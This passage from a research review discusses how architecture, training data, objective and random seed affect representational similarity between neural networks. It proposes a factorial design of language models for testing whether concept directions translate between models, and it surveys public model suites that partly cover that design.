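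Studies of other collections of models reach different conclusions. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) concludes that architecture is the main predictor of similarity, because its vision transformers form one cluster and its convolutional networks another. The transformers include CLIP and LLaVA, and standard versions of LLaVA use CLIP's image encoder, so inherited weights may partly explain that cluster. *MOSAIC* (2026), which compares models for microscope images of tissue, found that a shared objective raised similarity by 0.076 on average and a shared type of architecture by 0.051. In one of its groups, the only model trained on labels was also the only purely convolutional one. The two models with exactly the same architecture were less alike than other pairs on several scores, but a single pair is weak evidence about architecture in general.

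These disagreements are expected when the labels are correlated and each study uses its own selection of models. Regression doesn't solve the problem. The regression in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* includes both the amount of training text and the year of release, and it penalises large coefficients. Because these two properties often rise together, this method tends to split the effect between them even if only one is responsible.

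### Matched subsets

Researchers can reduce the overlap by selecting models that differ in only one respect. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) includes several such groups, including seven versions of CLIP that share an architecture and an objective but were trained on different collections of captioned web images. It also scores four models that differ only in their training images on how universal their representations are. The model trained only on faces scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

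The paper concludes that the choice of training data doesn't substantially change universality. This fits the results for the CLIP models, but their training collections are of the same general kind, so the small effect is weak evidence about what a larger change of data would do. The conclusion fits the results for faces less well, since training on faces roughly halved the score.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports a small crossed experiment in an appendix, with four convolutional architectures each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365, a collection of scenes. Similarities among the Places365 models were more consistent across test pictures than those among the ImageNet models. The paper concludes that the subject of the training pictures matters, although its main analysis found little effect of training data.

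These eight models would also suit a translation experiment. Researchers could fit maps between two architectures trained on the same pictures, between two versions of one architecture trained on different pictures, and between models that differ in both. However, the experiment would have no seed baseline, because there is only one copy of each model, and the two collections differ in their labels as well as their pictures.

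*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) varies architecture and training objective separately. It compares two types of network that process molecules, with one version of each trained to predict energy and another trained to predict the gap between two electron energy levels. Researchers can therefore check whether changing the objective has the same effect in both types of network, but they can't determine the effect of training data from this comparison.

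### Vision models compared with brains

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained their own models instead of sorting released ones. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled pictures. Five versions, with 21 million to 7 billion weights, learned from 1.7 billion ordinary photographs. The other three had 300 million weights each. One learned from 10 million photographs, one from 10 million satellite images and one from 10 million microscope images of cells.

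They then fitted linear maps from each model's activations to the brain activity of people looking at the same pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on pictures not used to fit the map. The score rose slightly with model size, from 0.096 for the smallest model to 0.107 for the one with 1.1 billion weights. The model trained on photographs scored higher than those trained on satellite or cell images, but all three improved during training.

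Raugel and colleagues conclude that model size, length of training and type of training picture each affect the score and also interact, but their design only partly supports this. They saved each model at many points in training, so they could compare sizes at different lengths of training. But they varied the type of picture at only one size, so they can't tell whether it would matter more in a larger model. The test also favored the model trained on photographs, because the test pictures showed everyday scenes and objects.

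A brain differs from all eight models in both substrate and experience. The scores therefore show which models are easier to relate to a brain, but not whether a concept translates from one model to another. Linear maps among the three 300-million-weight models would test that directly, because those models were trained on different pictures but share an architecture and training procedure. Someone would have to train a second copy of each model from a different random seed to provide a baseline.

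### What a full design needs

The smallest complete design has two architectures, two collections of text and several seeds for each combination. With three seeds each, that makes 12 models and 66 pairs of models.

| What differs within the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 12 |
| Seed and architecture | 18 |
| Seed and training data | 18 |
| Seed, architecture and training data | 18 |

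Each model appears in 11 pairs, so the 66 results are not independent. The 12 seed-only pairs include three from each of the four combinations, so each combination has its own seed baseline.

All models should use the same tokenizer. A tokenizer built from only one of the collections will split the other's words into more pieces, so changing the training data will also change how finely the text is split. Building the tokenizer from an equal mixture of both collections avoids most of this problem. The models should also train on the same number of tokens.

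The optimiser is harder to keep neutral. Results from Fu and colleagues suggest that using Muon for every model could favour the transformer and using AdamW could favour Mamba-2. The safest solution is to train each architecture with both optimisers, which doubles the number of models.

The held-out concepts should include some that are common in only one of the collections. Researchers should first check that a probe trained on the target model can detect the concept, especially for these concepts, since the target may never have learned them.

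Probing can find a direction that carries information the model doesn't use, so researchers should also test each transferred direction by steering, with the usual random control.

This design requires a modest amount of computation. By a common estimate, training takes 6 operations per weight per token, so training twelve models with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens each would take about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations. That is roughly a third of the computation needed to train one model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens.

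### What public models already supply

No public suite of language models appears to pair every architecture with every training dataset and train each pairing with several random seeds, though several suites cover part of this design.

The fifty Pythia runs from van der Wal and colleagues provide good baselines for variation between seeds at five model sizes, but only for one architecture and one collection of text. The researchers also published the shuffled text for each seed, cut into training sequences, so anyone could train a Mamba model on exactly the same sequences as one of the Pythia runs. This would match the data more closely than existing comparisons of Mamba and Pythia do.

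The best resource for varying training data is the suite of models that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained for *DataDecide*. It contains 1,050 transformers, combining 25 collections of text with 14 sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion weights) and three seeds. They wanted to test whether small models can be used to predict which collection will produce the best large model, but the suite is also well suited to translation experiments.

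Some of the collections differ in a single respect, such as whether they include computer code or posts from Reddit. Others mix two sources, Dolma and DCLM, in proportions of 25, 50 and 75%. If training data affect how well concepts translate, translatability should fall steadily as the share of DCLM rises. A steady decline would be stronger evidence than a single comparison between two collections.

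The suite has three limitations for this purpose. For models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, the runs with the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the planned training, so a fair seed baseline has to use the first run's checkpoint from the same point. Larger models also trained on more text, because each model saw about 100 tokens per parameter. Many of the training datasets come from Common Crawl, so their documents may overlap.

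*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes the closest match for architecture. The researchers trained 18 models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, combining three architectures (Pythia, Mamba and RWKV) with six seeds. All 18 use the same tokenizer. For each seed, the three architectures received the same sequences at the same steps, so the order of the data doesn't affect comparisons between them.

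| Models | Architectures | Collections of text | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia runs | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DataDecide | 1 | 25 | 3 |
| OpenWebText models | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Goldfish, main comparison | 1 | 9, each in its own language | 1 |

The set of OpenWebText models needs the least work to complete. Its training code is public, so researchers could train another 18 models on a second text collection with the same tokenizer and seeds. The full set would then cover every combination of three architectures and two collections, with six seeds each.

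The new models should probably train for longer than the existing ones, which trained for 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. In the Pythia runs, probes for sentiment, topic and other properties of language only started to improve at about that point, and most levelled off at around 20 billion tokens. A poor translation between models that stopped at 2 billion tokens might only mean that neither had finished learning the concept.
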